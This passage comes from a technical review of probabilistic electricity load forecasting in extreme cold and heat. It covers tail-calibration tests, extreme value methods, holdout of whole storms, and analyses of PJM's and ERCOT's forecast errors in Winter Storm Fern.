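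effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If storms last three days and the correlation is 0.5, 60 days count as only 30 independent days, and the upper bound on the miss rate doubles to about 10%. The analyst can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole storms instead of single days, which keeps related errors together, but the result is very rough with only four storms.

### Data from other regions and lower thresholds

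Pooling regions is one way to get more extreme days. Excess PIT values make this easy because each is relative to its own forecast, so values from a region with a 6 GW peak can be combined with those from a region with a 70 GW peak. Each region can also have its own threshold, such as its 99th percentile of load.

Pooling assumes the forecasts err in the same way everywhere. If the tail is too light in one region and too heavy in another, the errors can cancel. The same storms also hit neighbouring regions. By the formula above, with regions in place of days, 14 regions whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide as much evidence about a storm as 1.2 independent regions. Distant regions provide more independent evidence, but they differ more in buildings and heating, so their errors may be less relevant.

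The operator could instead lower the threshold, for example from the 99th to the 90th percentile, and have ten times as many exceedances. This assumes that forecasts err in the same way at both levels. For load, the assumption fails if backup heaters switch on only at temperatures reached on the more extreme days.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, show that testing calibration at a lower threshold can understate the error for record-breaking events. They tested three-day temperature forecasts for land areas worldwide in 2022, with thresholds based on local temperatures from 1979 to 2017. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the occurrence ratio was 1.14 at the 90th percentile but 1.48 for record-breaking heat. A statistical correction reversed the direction of the error, giving ratios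 of 0.89 at the 90th percentile and 0.72 for records.

Two AI weather models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, did better. The ratio for records was about 0.97 for WeatherNext2, and WeatherGen's ratio stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 at all thresholds. Their excess PIT values were also spread nearly evenly. This is encouraging for load forecasts, which depend heavily on temperature, but the study covers only heat and only one year. An operator worried about freezes would need the same test on extreme cold.

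The analyst should therefore compute the occurrence ratio at several thresholds and check whether it drifts. A ratio that stays near 1 from the 90th to the 98th percentile gives some support for trusting the forecast at slightly higher thresholds. A steady rise suggests that the error will be even larger where the data end.

### Training a model for the tail

Forecasters could also build tail calibration into the model from the start. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried this on wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, forecast three days ahead. Models normally learn by minimising a score such as the CRPS. The team added a penalty:

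training loss = CRPS + γ × penalty

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. One penalty was the tail error, the average gap between a combined curve like R(u) and the line a calibrated forecast would follow. The other was the threshold-weighted CRPS. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile.

The team trained three kinds of model: a linear one, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a truncated normal distribution, and a generative network that outputs 250 possible wind speeds without assuming any shape for their distribution. When trained on the CRPS alone, all three had good overall calibration but poor tail calibration, so greater flexibility did not solve the problem. The table shows how the penalties changed the results on later data, with γ at 5. Positive numbers are improvements.

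| Model | Penalty | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail error | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Neural network | Tail error | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Generative network | Tail error | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |

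The 187% loss is relative to the linear model's small overall calibration error, so in absolute terms the tail improved more than the rest worsened. Even so, the weighted CRPS seems the better first choice, because it improved the tail by 45 to 49% in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising the tail error directly improved the tail more in two of the models, but with larger losses elsewhere.

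The team also tried a penalty on the excess PIT values alone, without the occurrence ratio. The sizes of the excesses then matched the forecasts better, but every other measure became much worse. A model can apparently satisfy the severity condition easily by getting the frequency wrong.

The team also trained each network 100 times in the ordinary way, changing only the random elements. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. For the first type of network, it ranged from reasonable to very poor. An operator that regularly retrains such a network could therefore end up with much worse tail calibration after a single retraining, with almost no change in the average score. Both penalties reduced this variation. They helped most where tail calibration had been poor, and could slightly worsen it where it was already good.

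### Correcting a finished model

Many operators buy their forecasts or cannot easily retrain the model. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, propose a correction that needs only the issued forecasts and their outcomes. It learns from past days how often load passed the threshold for each forecast probability, and how the excess PIT values spread. For a load y above t, the corrected forecast is

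F′(y) = 1 − P′ + P′ × s(z)

P′ is the corrected probability of passing the threshold t, z is the excess PIT that the original forecast would give to y, and s adjusts z so that past values of z would have been evenly spread. For example, if load passed the threshold on 10% of the days with a forecast probability of 5%, P′ is about 10% for such forecasts. The relative probabilities below the threshold stay the same.

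On eight standard datasets, none of them grid forecasts, the correction reduced the average tail error of a CRPS-trained network from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. Combining it with training on the weighted CRPS gave the lowest average error, 12.9 points. In two-thirds of cases, the tail correction had a smaller tail error than a common method that corrects the whole PIT distribution at once. But the tail correction's threshold was only the 90th percentile, far below the levels that matter in a freeze.

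With few exceedances, the correction can make calibration worse. Shahroudi and Kull give an error bound for the adjustment of sizes, which for the full correction at 95% confidence is

maximum error ≤ √(ln 40 / 2m)

where m is the number of independent exceedances. With 12 exceedances the bound is 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 300 it is 0.08. An operator with 12 days from four storms should therefore apply only a small part of the correction, or none. In the simulations, such caution removed much of the harm.

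### Conformal intervals beyond the data

Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 999 past errors for a finite 99.9% interval. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) avoids this requirement by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest errors and calculating the required quantile from that distribution.

The fitted quantile is uncertain, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. If that interval covers the true (1 − α₁) quantile with probability 1 − α₂, the final forecast interval reaches its target coverage as long as

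(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α

For a 99.9% interval, α₁ and α₂ can each be 0.05%. In simulations with few past errors, intervals based on the fitted quantile alone covered too few outcomes. Adding the safety margin usually raised coverage to the required level, and often above it.

The team tested the method on one-day-ahead forecasts of the river Aare's flow at Bern. They used ten years of daily data to set the intervals and the next 38 years to test them, and gave more weight to past errors from the same season. At the two highest confidence levels, the ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the new method's intervals stayed finite and met their target coverage for every base model.

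The result is less conclusive at the highest level, 99.99%, where a calibrated interval should miss only 1.4 times in 38 years. An interval with twice the intended miss rate would still have about a 6% chance of no misses. Because the method relies on the Pareto approximation, it also lacks the guarantee that ordinary conformal prediction has for any number of past errors. The coverage is still only an average over all days. The team left out data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed, and a grid operator would face the same problem with changes in load.

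### Applications to load and wind power

Grid forecasters were using extreme value theory before the test of tail calibration was available. Browell and Fasiolo (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, forecast net load in 14 regions of Great Britain, using half-hourly data from 2014 to 2018. They estimated the middle of each distribution by quantile regression and attached generalized Pareto tails, in most regions below the 2.5% and above the 97.5% quantile. They fixed the scale of the tails in one version and let it vary with expected net load, wind speed and sunshine in another.

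Quantile regression alone was miscalibrated below 1% and above 99% in every region. Both versions with Pareto tails were consistent with calibration in a check that allowed for correlation between successive half-hours. The variable tails were also narrower on average. For a risk of four hours a year, they reduced the upward reserve requirement by 14% overall compared with the fixed tails, but increased it in about 30% of half-hours, when a fixed tail would leave an operator with more risk than intended.

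This is good evidence that Pareto tails help on a real grid, but it does not show how well they would perform in a freeze. The check covers the far tail of each half-hour's forecast, whatever the weather. Browell and Fasiolo point out that the largest forecast errors do not necessarily occur in extreme weather, which is often well forecast. A year of half-hourly data should also contain only about nine exceedances per region at the 0.05% level, and all nine could fall on one day.

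For wind power, *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) uses Pareto tails below the 5% quantile and above the 95% quantile, with separate parameters for each forecast horizon. In long-term planning, *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) describes joint extreme value models of high demand and low renewable output, which use only the part of the data where shortages arise. Evaluations of newer general-purpose models have used less extreme quantiles. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which examines pretrained time-series models, bases its tail check on the 10% and 90% quantiles and leaves levels such as 0.1% and 99.9% to future work.

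None of these studies applies the full test of occurrence and severity to load or wind power. The closest application is to wind speed, which alone is not enough to predict power when turbines shut down. An operator could run the test on load with little extra work, but only if it saves forecasts that describe the whole upper tail.

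## 2025 and 2026: testing learned models on storms they have not seen

Several papers from 2026 report that new load models perform well in extreme weather. In the most striking result, Debnath and Mia's 90% intervals covered 88.9% of outcomes in the Texas freeze, compared with 58.3% for a standard LSTM. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the freeze does not seem to have been entirely new to the model, and the recorded load seems to have differed from true demand. A sound test holds out whole storms from training and uses the weather forecasts available at the time. Because there are few such storms, some researchers also propose constructing artificial ones.

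### Three new models

Debnath and Mia's model is a transformer, a neural network that learns which parts of its input to combine. They trained it on load data from PJM, Texas, Germany, France and Great Britain for 2015 to 2020, and tested it on data from 2022 and 2023. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals in extreme weather, averaged over the five grids.

| Method | Heatwaves | Cold snaps |
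|---|---|---|
| LSTM with single-number forecasts | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| LSTM trained on quantiles | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Five networks combined | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| Conformal prediction | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| Debnath and Mia's model | 89.6% | 90.1% |

The new model's large lead is over the weakest method. Conformal prediction, applied to an ordinary transformer, comes within about one percentage point of the new model. The conformal intervals were 23% wider over PJM's whole test period, so the new model's main advantage is sharpness.

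The LSTM outputs single numbers, and the paper's charts show a fixed band around them, 2 GW on either side in one case and 1.2 GW in another. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 GW, these bands would cover 68% and 45% of outcomes, and covering 90% would require 3.3 GW on either side. A fixed band also can't widen during a storm. The only published comparison for the freeze is with this LSTM.

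Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, tackle the shortage of extreme days directly. Their model is a neural process, a network that receives a set of past days along with tomorrow's inputs and outputs a normal distribution for each hour. The standard version gives every past day equal weight. Theirs weights day i by its learned similarity sᵢ to tomorrow:

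wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favor similar days. If the set contains nine mild days with a similarity of 0 and one freezing day with a similarity of 2, equal weighting would give the freezing day 10% of the weight. This method gives it 45% when τ is 1 and 86% when τ is 0.5. The method still needs at least one relevant day in the record.

Hu and colleagues report a mean squared error 22% lower than the strongest competitor's, but their results table shows smaller reductions. On PJM data, the new model's error is 0.95 in scaled units and the standard neural process's is 0.99, a 4% difference, which is smaller than the stated uncertainty. On a utility's data from 1985 to 1992, the errors are 0.10 and 0.11, a reduction of at most 17% even with favourable rounding. The study doesn't measure coverage.

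Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, combined a transformer with a convolutional network, which picks out short local patterns. They trained the model on Texas data from 2018 to 2022, chose its settings using 2023 data and tested it on 2024 and 2025. Its mean absolute percentage error was 1.18% overall and 2.07% on 142 cases flagged as extreme. On the flagged cases, the transformer alone had an error of 2.61% and the convolutional network alone 3.48%.

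Their training penalises forecasts that stray far from a fixed temperature curve or change by more than about 4,800 MW in an hour. The two penalties together cut the root mean squared error on the flagged cases by 14.7%. But the hourly limit is the 99.5th percentile of changes in the training data, so the real change in load exceeded it in about 219 hours over five years. If many of those hours fell in storms, the penalty would discourage correct load forecasts during those storms.

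### Whether the storm was new to the model

Abubakkar and colleagues' training data include the Texas freeze, so their results concern only later events, such as the Arctic outbreak of January 2024.

Debnath and Mia describe the freeze as part of their test data, but according to their table of dates, they used January to June 2021 to fit the final correction of the quantiles and to decide when to stop training. The leak is probably small, since the freeze took up only a few days of those six months and the correction raised coverage on PJM data by just half a percentage point. It cannot explain a gap of 30 points. A separate result for PJM during Winter Storm Elliott would still be cleaner evidence, because that storm fell within the reserved test years.

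It is harder to tell whether a storm is new to a pretrained time-series model, which learns from large collections of data from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. Zhao and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot fully audit these collections, so a model may forecast a past storm well partly because it memorized the data. Amazon has been relatively open about the training data for its Chronos-2 model. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) reports that the listed energy data include wind farms and London smart meters, but no series from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The model became public in October 2025, so its original training data cannot include the storms of January 2026.

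Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, compared four pretrained models with four trained from scratch on day-ahead load in New England, California and an unnamed utility. They found none of these datasets in the disclosed pretraining data. When the models had no weather forecasts, Chronos-2 had the lowest error on all three datasets. But they gave each model one score, averaged across its quantiles and over whole test years, so Chronos-2's 99% quantile remains untested. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, tested five pretrained models on Texas load, wind and solar output, but their data cover only 2017 and 2018.

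### The recorded load and the weather inputs

For nearly three days of the Texas freeze, recorded load measured the power supplied, which was far below demand. Debnath and Mia took hourly load from ERCOT's archive and describe no adjustment for this. If demand was 75 GW and ERCOT could supply only 50 GW, a forecast interval from 72 to 78 GW would contain demand but count as a miss, while one from 48 to 54 GW would count as a success. The model's inputs include the previous week's load, so once the cuts had begun, its forecasts could have followed the reduced supply. High coverage in those hours could therefore be a bad sign, and neither 88.9% nor 58.3% is a good measure of how well the models forecast demand.

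Data cleaning can also remove the hours when extreme events occur. Debnath and Mia treat any hourly load more than three standard deviations from the median of the surrounding week as missing. They expect the filter to keep genuine extremes, and say missing data make up at most 0.4% of the total. But 0.4% of nine years of hourly data for one grid is up to 315 hours, enough to include the worst hours of several storms.

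Debnath and Mia used observed weather, though they acknowledge that an operator would need forecasts. Hu and colleagues included a forecast of the next day's temperature in their PJM test, which is closer to practice. Abubakkar and colleagues forecast only one hour ahead. By then, the latest load already reflects most of a storm's effect, and it is too late to start a slow-starting power plant.

Kaljevic and colleagues show that giving models perfect weather information can change which one looks best. For the unnamed utility, where temperature was the only weather input, they first tested the models with actual temperatures. Chronos-2, with extra training on local data, had an error of 1.99%, and TimesNet, a network trained only on local data, had 2.24%. When the team added noise as large as the errors of a simple statistical temperature forecast, Chronos-2's error rose to 2.58% and TimesNet's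 to 2.47%. The noise was milder than real forecast error in one respect, because it was independent from hour to hour. If a cold front arrives six hours early, a real forecast is too warm for all six hours.

### Extreme days are not the same as storms

Debnath and Mia define a cold snap as at least three consecutive days when the minimum temperature is in the lowest 5% for the calendar month. Choosing days by weather avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but this definition also counts a cool spell in July, which puts no strain on the grid. Heatwaves and cold snaps together make up 6.2% to 9.8% of their test hours, or roughly 45 to 72 days in two years. Most of those days were probably far milder than the Texas freeze.

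The other two studies select extreme events by the load that occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to their scores. Hu and colleagues flag days whose load curve differs sharply from those of the seven days before and after. This method could flag a holiday and miss the middle of a long freeze, when neighbouring days look alike. Abubakkar and colleagues flag load values far from the median of a rolling month, so their 142 cases may come from a few weather events. Their table lists an older transformer model with an error of 1.30% on extreme events, lower than the new model's 2.07%, but they warn that the two figures use different definitions of "extreme".

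Even the result for the Texas freeze is in effect a single observation, because the hours it covers share the same cold air, weather errors and load shedding. Its two coverage figures would fit, for example, a 72-hour window with 64 outcomes inside one model's intervals and 42 inside the other's.

### Holding out whole storms

A random split puts neighbouring hours of one storm into both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by overfitting to that storm. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured this effect in models that predict how many customers lose power. On data from the US East Coast for 2018 to 2023, the models did well with random splits. When the team held out whole events or whole states, accuracy fell substantially, and the models often did no better than a trivial baseline.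 The drop should be smaller for load models, because load follows temperature more regularly than storm damage follows wind, but its size can only be found by running the same test on them.

*From Forecast to Action* (2025), which predicts outages in typhoons, holds out each of four typhoons in turn and trains on the other three. In one of these runs, the three typhoons supplied 232,332 data sequences, so even a huge dataset can contain very few storms. The paper sets aside a random fifth of these sequences for validation, so the validation data come from the same storms as the training data. Reserving a whole storm for validation too would be safer.

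A load forecaster with data from eight past cold spells could remove one of them, along with a week on either side because load models use recent load as an input. The forecaster would then train the model, choose its settings and fit any calibration on the remaining data, forecast the removed cold spell, and repeat the process for the other seven. This shows how the model handles a cold spell it has not seen. Testing what an operator could have achieved at the time also requires training data that ends before the cold spell.

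The forecaster should use the weather forecasts issued before each storm. Yu and Tang did something similar with PJM's archived load and temperature forecasts. They fitted distributions of the daily peak to data from 2022 and 2023, using load forecasts from 5:45 on the previous day, and kept 2024 for testing. Their method would have scheduled 38% less capacity over that year. But it is designed for a shortage probability of 0.027% a day, or one shortage in ten years. A method with ten times that risk would still have a 37% chance of a year without a shortage.

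Today's weather models can do better than old forecasts suggest, so weather services also run current models from past observations to produce "reforecasts". With an AI weather model, the forecaster must also check that the storm being reforecast was not in the training data.

Demand has changed since the older storms, so a replay has to translate their load into today's terms. One way is to use a reference load model, refitted for each period and run on the storm's actual weather:

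replayed load = reference load today × (actual load then / reference load then)

If the reference model gives 60 GW for the old storm and actual load was 63 GW, demand was 5% higher than the model's estimate. If today's version of the model gives 70 GW for the same weather, adding the same 5% gives a replayed load of 73.5 GW. The reference model must differ from the model under test, or the test becomes circular. The calculation assumes that the gap is still 5%, but it may be larger if many more homes now have heat pumps. For hours with load shedding, the forecaster must either estimate demand or leave those hours out.

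Results should then list the coverage and the largest under-forecast for each storm. If 90% intervals cover 98%, 97%, 96% and 69% of hours in four equally long storms, the pooled coverage is 90%, which hides a serious failure in the fourth. A model that passes in all eight storms could still fail in up to 31% of future ones, at 95% confidence and assuming future storms resemble past ones.

### Constructed storms

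Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should supplement this small supply of storms with constructed scenarios. An ordinary test case is a pair, the past data X and the outcome Y that followed. Theirs has five parts:

(X̃, Ỹ, Θ, φ, δ)

Θ describes the scenario, for example a temperature drop of 15°C in 12 hours. The rule φ applies it to real data, so X̃ = φ(X; Θ). Ỹ is the correct answer in the scenario, and δ is a difficulty rating that rises with its severity. Instead of one average over a test year, the tester reports the expected loss of a forecasting model f for each scenario:

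E[loss(f(X̃), Ỹ) | Θ]

The settings in Θ should be quantities an operator would recognise. They should describe a cause, be adjustable in severity and combine into compound events. Zhao and colleagues want tests to cover short events and lasting changes, in single variables and in several at once. For a grid, the tests could include a brief demand spike, load that no longer matches the temperature, a lasting change in demand while some meters are offline, and a fault that spreads from one system to another.

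Testing a model on increasingly severe conditions shows where it starts to fail. For example, the four invented models from the discussion of Winter Storm Elliott were all trained on evenings down to −8°C. As the tester lowers the temperature one degree at a time, the decision tree's error first exceeds 5% at −9°C, the straight line's at −10°C and the quadratic curve's at −13°C, while the error of the model with two straight lines never exceeds 5%.

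That last result depends entirely on what load the tester treats as correct. When a scenario only corrupts the inputs, for example with a frozen temperature sensor, the correct answer is still the load that actually occurred. When the scenario makes the weather colder, nobody knows the true load, so the tester has to assume a curve relating load to temperature. Here, the tester assumed the same curve as the two-line model. If demand instead levelled off at −10°C because every heater was already running constantly, load at −15°C would be 43.5 GW. The two-line model would then be 6 GW too high, and the straight line would be almost exactly right.

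Zhao and colleagues answer three objections, including that larger pretrained models will eventually have learned from enough storms to handle the next one. They reply that the next failure may be unlike any past one, and that good forecasts of past storms can't be used to tell whether a model learned the mechanism or memorised the data. A scenario constructed at test time is much harder to memorise. Their reply is a good reason to test large models, but it doesn't show that scale won't help. They list stress tests of pretrained models as work still to be done.

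Zhao and colleagues also respond to the possible objection that real disasters are better evidence than synthetic ones. They argue that realism depends on a scenario's structure, not its origin, and that developers of self-driving cars routinely test on constructed scenarios. This is convincing for sensor faults and missing data, but weaker for record cold, because nobody has measured the structure of demand in those conditions.

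The remaining objection is that developers will tune their models to the published scenarios. Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing the types of settings but keeping some combinations secret. They also point out that developers can overfit ordinary benchmarks too, though this is harder to see.

Stress tests cannot show how often a model will fail. For a set of scenarios that covers every possibility without overlap,

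P(failure) = Σ P(scenario) × P(failure | scenario)

A stress test provides evidence only about the second factor. The quadratic curve breaks at −13°C however often such cold occurs, and that frequency has to come from weather records and climate models. For the same reason, coverage over a set of constructed storms does not test calibration, because it depends on how many severe storms the tester included. The breaking point is still useful, since an operator can plan for larger errors whenever the weather forecast approaches it.

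## January 2026: forecasts that ran too high in Winter Storm Fern, and the part played by weather forecasts

Winter Storm Fern brought snow, ice and lasting cold to the eastern two-thirds of the United States from 23 January 2026. PJM and ERCOT both forecast far too much demand, whereas PJM had forecast too little in Winter Storm Elliott. Weather forecasts that were too cold explain roughly half of PJM's largest error. In Texas, large customers used much less power than usual.

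No operator had to shed load. NERC's chief executive told Congress that the storm was less cold than first forecast and that closed schools and businesses had reduced demand (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). About a million people still lost power, because ice brought down trees and local lines.

### PJM's forecast of a record

On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of 147.347 GW for 8:00 on 27 January. That would have broken its winter record, an hourly average of 143.9 GW from January 2025. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) gives a preliminary peak of 136.4 GW for 27 January, so the forecast was 10.9 GW, or 8%, too high. Load during the storm was highest on 29 January, when it briefly reached 140.049 GW.

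The forecast for 27 January hardly changed as the day approached and was still 147,242 MW at 18:00 the day before. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, found that PJM's day-ahead error at the peak was 7.65% on 27 January and 5.41% on 28 January. The average for the month was 1.87%, well within the usual target of 3%.

Fern did set a record for sustained demand. Romero Luna (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, reports an average load of 125,573 MW over the ten days from 24 January, 5.6% more than in any earlier ten-day period. A check limited to record peaks would exclude this storm.

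### How much of the error came from the weather forecast

A backcast would separate the weather forecast's error from the load model's. PJM's explanation of its 147 GW forecast can serve as a rough substitute. PJM started from the 2025 record and added about 2 GW for load growth and about 2 GW for colder weather. It expected the effective temperature, which adjusts air temperature for wind, to be 2°F lower than on the record day. This implies that load rises by about 1 GW for each degree the temperature falls.

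PJM had forecast an effective temperature of −2°F (−19°C) for 27 January, and the actual figure was 4°F (−16°C). The error divides as follows:

weather part = 6°F × 1 GW per °F = 6 GW

remainder = 10.9 GW − 6 GW = 4.9 GW

The weather forecast thus accounts for about 55% of the error. On the day, a PJM spokesperson told S&P Global that temperatures were only "slightly warmer" than forecast.

This split depends heavily on the rounded figure for gigawatts per degree. At 0.7 GW per degree, the part due to weather falls to 4.2 GW, and at 1.8 GW per degree, weather accounts for the entire error. The split also applies only to the forecast of 22 January. PJM says the weather forecasts were still much too cold a day ahead, but if the temperatures they predicted had risen at all by then, weather accounts for less of the day-ahead error.

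The error in the forecast for 30 January divides in much the same way. PA Environment Daily (2026), relaying PJM's figures from 27 January, gives an expected peak of 148.0 GW, which was 9.5 GW too high. Effective temperatures were 5°F higher than forecast, so weather accounts for about 5 GW of the error. This time, PJM had lowered its forecast to 141.7 GW by the evening before.

The remainder could come from closures, an overestimate of load growth or the load model's ordinary error. Applying PJM's reasoning to several days gives some idea of which. The expected load in the table is 143.9 GW plus 2 GW for growth, minus 1 GW for each degree that the effective temperature was above 0°F, its value on the record day.

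| Day | Effective temperature | Expected load | Actual peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 20 January (before the storm) | 7°F | 138.9 GW | 131.5 GW | −7.4 GW |
| Monday 26 January | 5°F | 140.9 GW | 134.0 GW | −6.9 GW |
| Tuesday 27 January | 4°F | 141.9 GW | 136.4 GW | −5.5 GW |
| Wednesday 28 January | 4°F | 141.9 GW | 136.6 GW | −5.3 GW |
| Thursday 29 January | 5°F | 140.9 GW | 139.0 GW | −1.9 GW |
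| Friday 30 January | 5°F | 140.9 GW | 138.5 GW | −2.4 GW |

The difference shrank during the week of the storm, as it would if schools and offices were reopening. But it was even larger on 20 January, before the snow arrived. Buildings lose their stored heat gradually, so load may keep rising through a cold spell even at a constant temperature. Closures and the length of the cold would produce similar patterns, so the two effects can't be told apart in these six days.

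### Closures announced after the deadline

PJM has to publish its day-ahead load forecast by 13:00, but schools usually announce closures between 22:00 and 5:00, shortly before the morning peak. PJM adds that the announcements have no common format and are hard to translate into megawatts, and that remote work has made closures more common.

A forecaster can still estimate the probability of closures from the snow forecast. In an invented example, the expected load is 142 GW if schools and offices open and 137 GW if they close, with a standard deviation of 2 GW either way. If closures have an 80% chance, the average forecast should fall by 4 GW, from 142 to 138 GW. The 95% quantile falls by only 1.9 GW, from 145.3 to 143.4 GW, because there is still a 20% chance that schools and offices open. An operator who prepares for the 95% quantile can therefore schedule about 1.9 GW less generation,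 rather than 4 GW less.

### What the high forecasts cost

On 27 January, electricity buyers came much closer to the actual load than PJM did. Their bids in the day-ahead market added up to 137.2 GW for the morning peak. The table compares each day's highest load with the bids and with PJM's forecasts from the evening before.

| Day | PJM's forecast | Buyers' bids | Actual peak | Forecast error | Bid error |
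|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 147.2 GW | 137.2 GW | 136.4 GW | +10.8 GW | +0.8 GW |
| 28 January | 144.4 GW | 133.2 GW | 136.6 GW | +7.8 GW | −3.4 GW |
| 29 January | 141.4 GW | 135.9 GW | 139.0 GW | +2.4 GW | −3.1 GW |
| 30 January | 141.7 GW | 132.6 GW | 138.5 GW | +3.2 GW | −5.9 GW |

The bids had an average error of 3.3 GW, compared with 6.1 GW for the forecasts, but the bids were too low on three of the four days. The pinball loss for the 95% quantile, which penalizes a missing megawatt 19 times as heavily as an unneeded one, is about 2,900 MW for the bids and about 300 MW for the forecasts. Bids are also not forecasts, since buyers can get the rest of their power in the real-time market.

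Starting plants that turn out to be unnecessary is still expensive. According to Romero Luna, PJM's uplift, which pays plants for costs that market prices did not cover, was $805 million over the ten days. The load forecast was only one reason for these payments. PJM also scheduled plants early because it was unsure of their gas supply and because some could not start reliably in severe cold.

PJM made these decisions well before the usual day-ahead deadline. To run gas plants over the weekend, it had to commit them by 9:00 on 23 January, and the commitment lasted until Tuesday morning. The forecast of 147 GW was one of the peaks it planned for, so accuracy four or five days ahead mattered at least as much as accuracy the day before.

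Early scheduling probably prevented some failures. Romero Luna credits PJM's more cautious approach with reducing fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of Elliott to about 1,600 MW at the peak of Fern. Monongahela Power, a utility, disputes the bill, arguing that the early scheduling may have broken PJM's rules, and wants to recover $145 million (Howland, 2026, *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*). PJM has asked FERC to dismiss the complaint.

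### Texas and its large customers

ERCOT forecast a peak of about 84,500 MW, assuming that no customers would cut their use. The actual peak, on 26 January, was 75,572 MW (ERCOT, 2026), so the forecast was nearly 12% above it.

The explanation changed over the following weeks. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), dated 28 January, named two main causes: closures, and cloud cover that kept some areas slightly warmer than expected. ERCOT later estimated in its monthly report how much less power large customers had used than normal.

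| Customers | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas operations | 4,200 MW |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 4,100 MW |
| Steel plants | 420 MW |
| Data centres | 170 MW |
| Hydrogen and electrofuel plants | 75 MW |

The reductions add up to almost 9 GW. Adding them back gives ERCOT's adjusted peak of 84,558 MW, which is 58 MW above its forecast of 84,500 MW.

This match is limited evidence that the forecast was accurate, because the adjusted peak does not add back demand lost to closures or to warmer weather than forecast. If those two together lowered demand by 2 GW, for example, load on an ordinary working day in the forecast weather would have reached about 86.6 GW, and the forecast would have been 2 GW too low. The reductions it does add back are also estimates.

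ERCOT's explanation of its forecast is also consistent with an underestimate. ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) puts the forecast about 5 GW above the February 2025 peak and attributes an estimated 4 GW of that to load growth. That leaves about 1 GW to account for a temperature of 18.9°F (−7°C) instead of 24.7°F (−4°C), which seems small in a state where most homes use electric heating.

### When customers react to the storm

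Once large customers cut back in response to prices or warnings, recorded load no longer measures what people would otherwise have used:

recorded load = underlying demand − reductions

In an invented example, two storms bring the same weather and the same underlying demand of 80 GW, including 4 GW from cryptocurrency mines. In the first, high prices lead the mines to shut down, so meters record 76 GW. In the second, high wind generation keeps prices low and the mines keep running, so load is 80 GW. A model trained on the first storm with only weather and calendar inputs would forecast 4 GW too little for the second. Lowering forecasts after Fern to match recorded load could cause the same error.

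A high forecast can also lead customers to cut back, by raising day-ahead prices and prompting warnings, and these cuts then make the forecast look too high. Miller (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern's Impacts on Power Markets*, reports that Texas day-ahead prices peaked above $1,800 per MWh, while the real-time price for the same hour was only $270. ERCOT had also contacted large customers before the storm. These facts are consistent with this effect but do not prove it, because warmer weather and closures would also have lowered the real-time price.

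Some reductions may have been involuntary. According to PJM, US gas production fell by about 10 billion cubic feet a day during the storm, mostly in Texas. Wells and processing plants that stop in the cold also stop using electricity. Such reductions depend on temperature and ice, so a forecaster should model them differently from a mine's response to prices.

Records should list underlying demand and demand reductions separately, so that each forecast can be compared with the quantity it was meant to predict. ERCOT's forecast assumed no reductions, so it should be compared with an estimate of underlying demand, not with 75,572 MW. To schedule plants, ERCOT also needs a probability distribution for the reductions, because the grid would be short of power if ERCOT relied on 4 GW of reductions that didn't happen.

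Past storms are a poor source for such a distribution because the customers keep changing. By January, ERCOT had approved 8,786 MW of large loads for connection but had seen less than half of that in use. Much of the remaining demand may disappear when prices rise if it comes from cryptocurrency mines, but most of it may stay if it comes from data centres, which cut their use very little in Fern.

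### Two storms with opposite errors

In September 2026, FERC and NERC published their joint *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*. FERC says the grid performed strongly and plant outages were comparable to those of January 2025. The review credits better preparation, early commitment of power plants and federal emergency orders, but lists load forecasting as an area for improvement.

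PJM's forecasts were too low in Elliott and too high in Fern, but the signs of two errors are almost no evidence of whether the forecasts are biased. Two independent errors have opposite signs half the time if the forecast is unbiased, and still 27% of the time if its bias is as large as the standard deviation of its errors.

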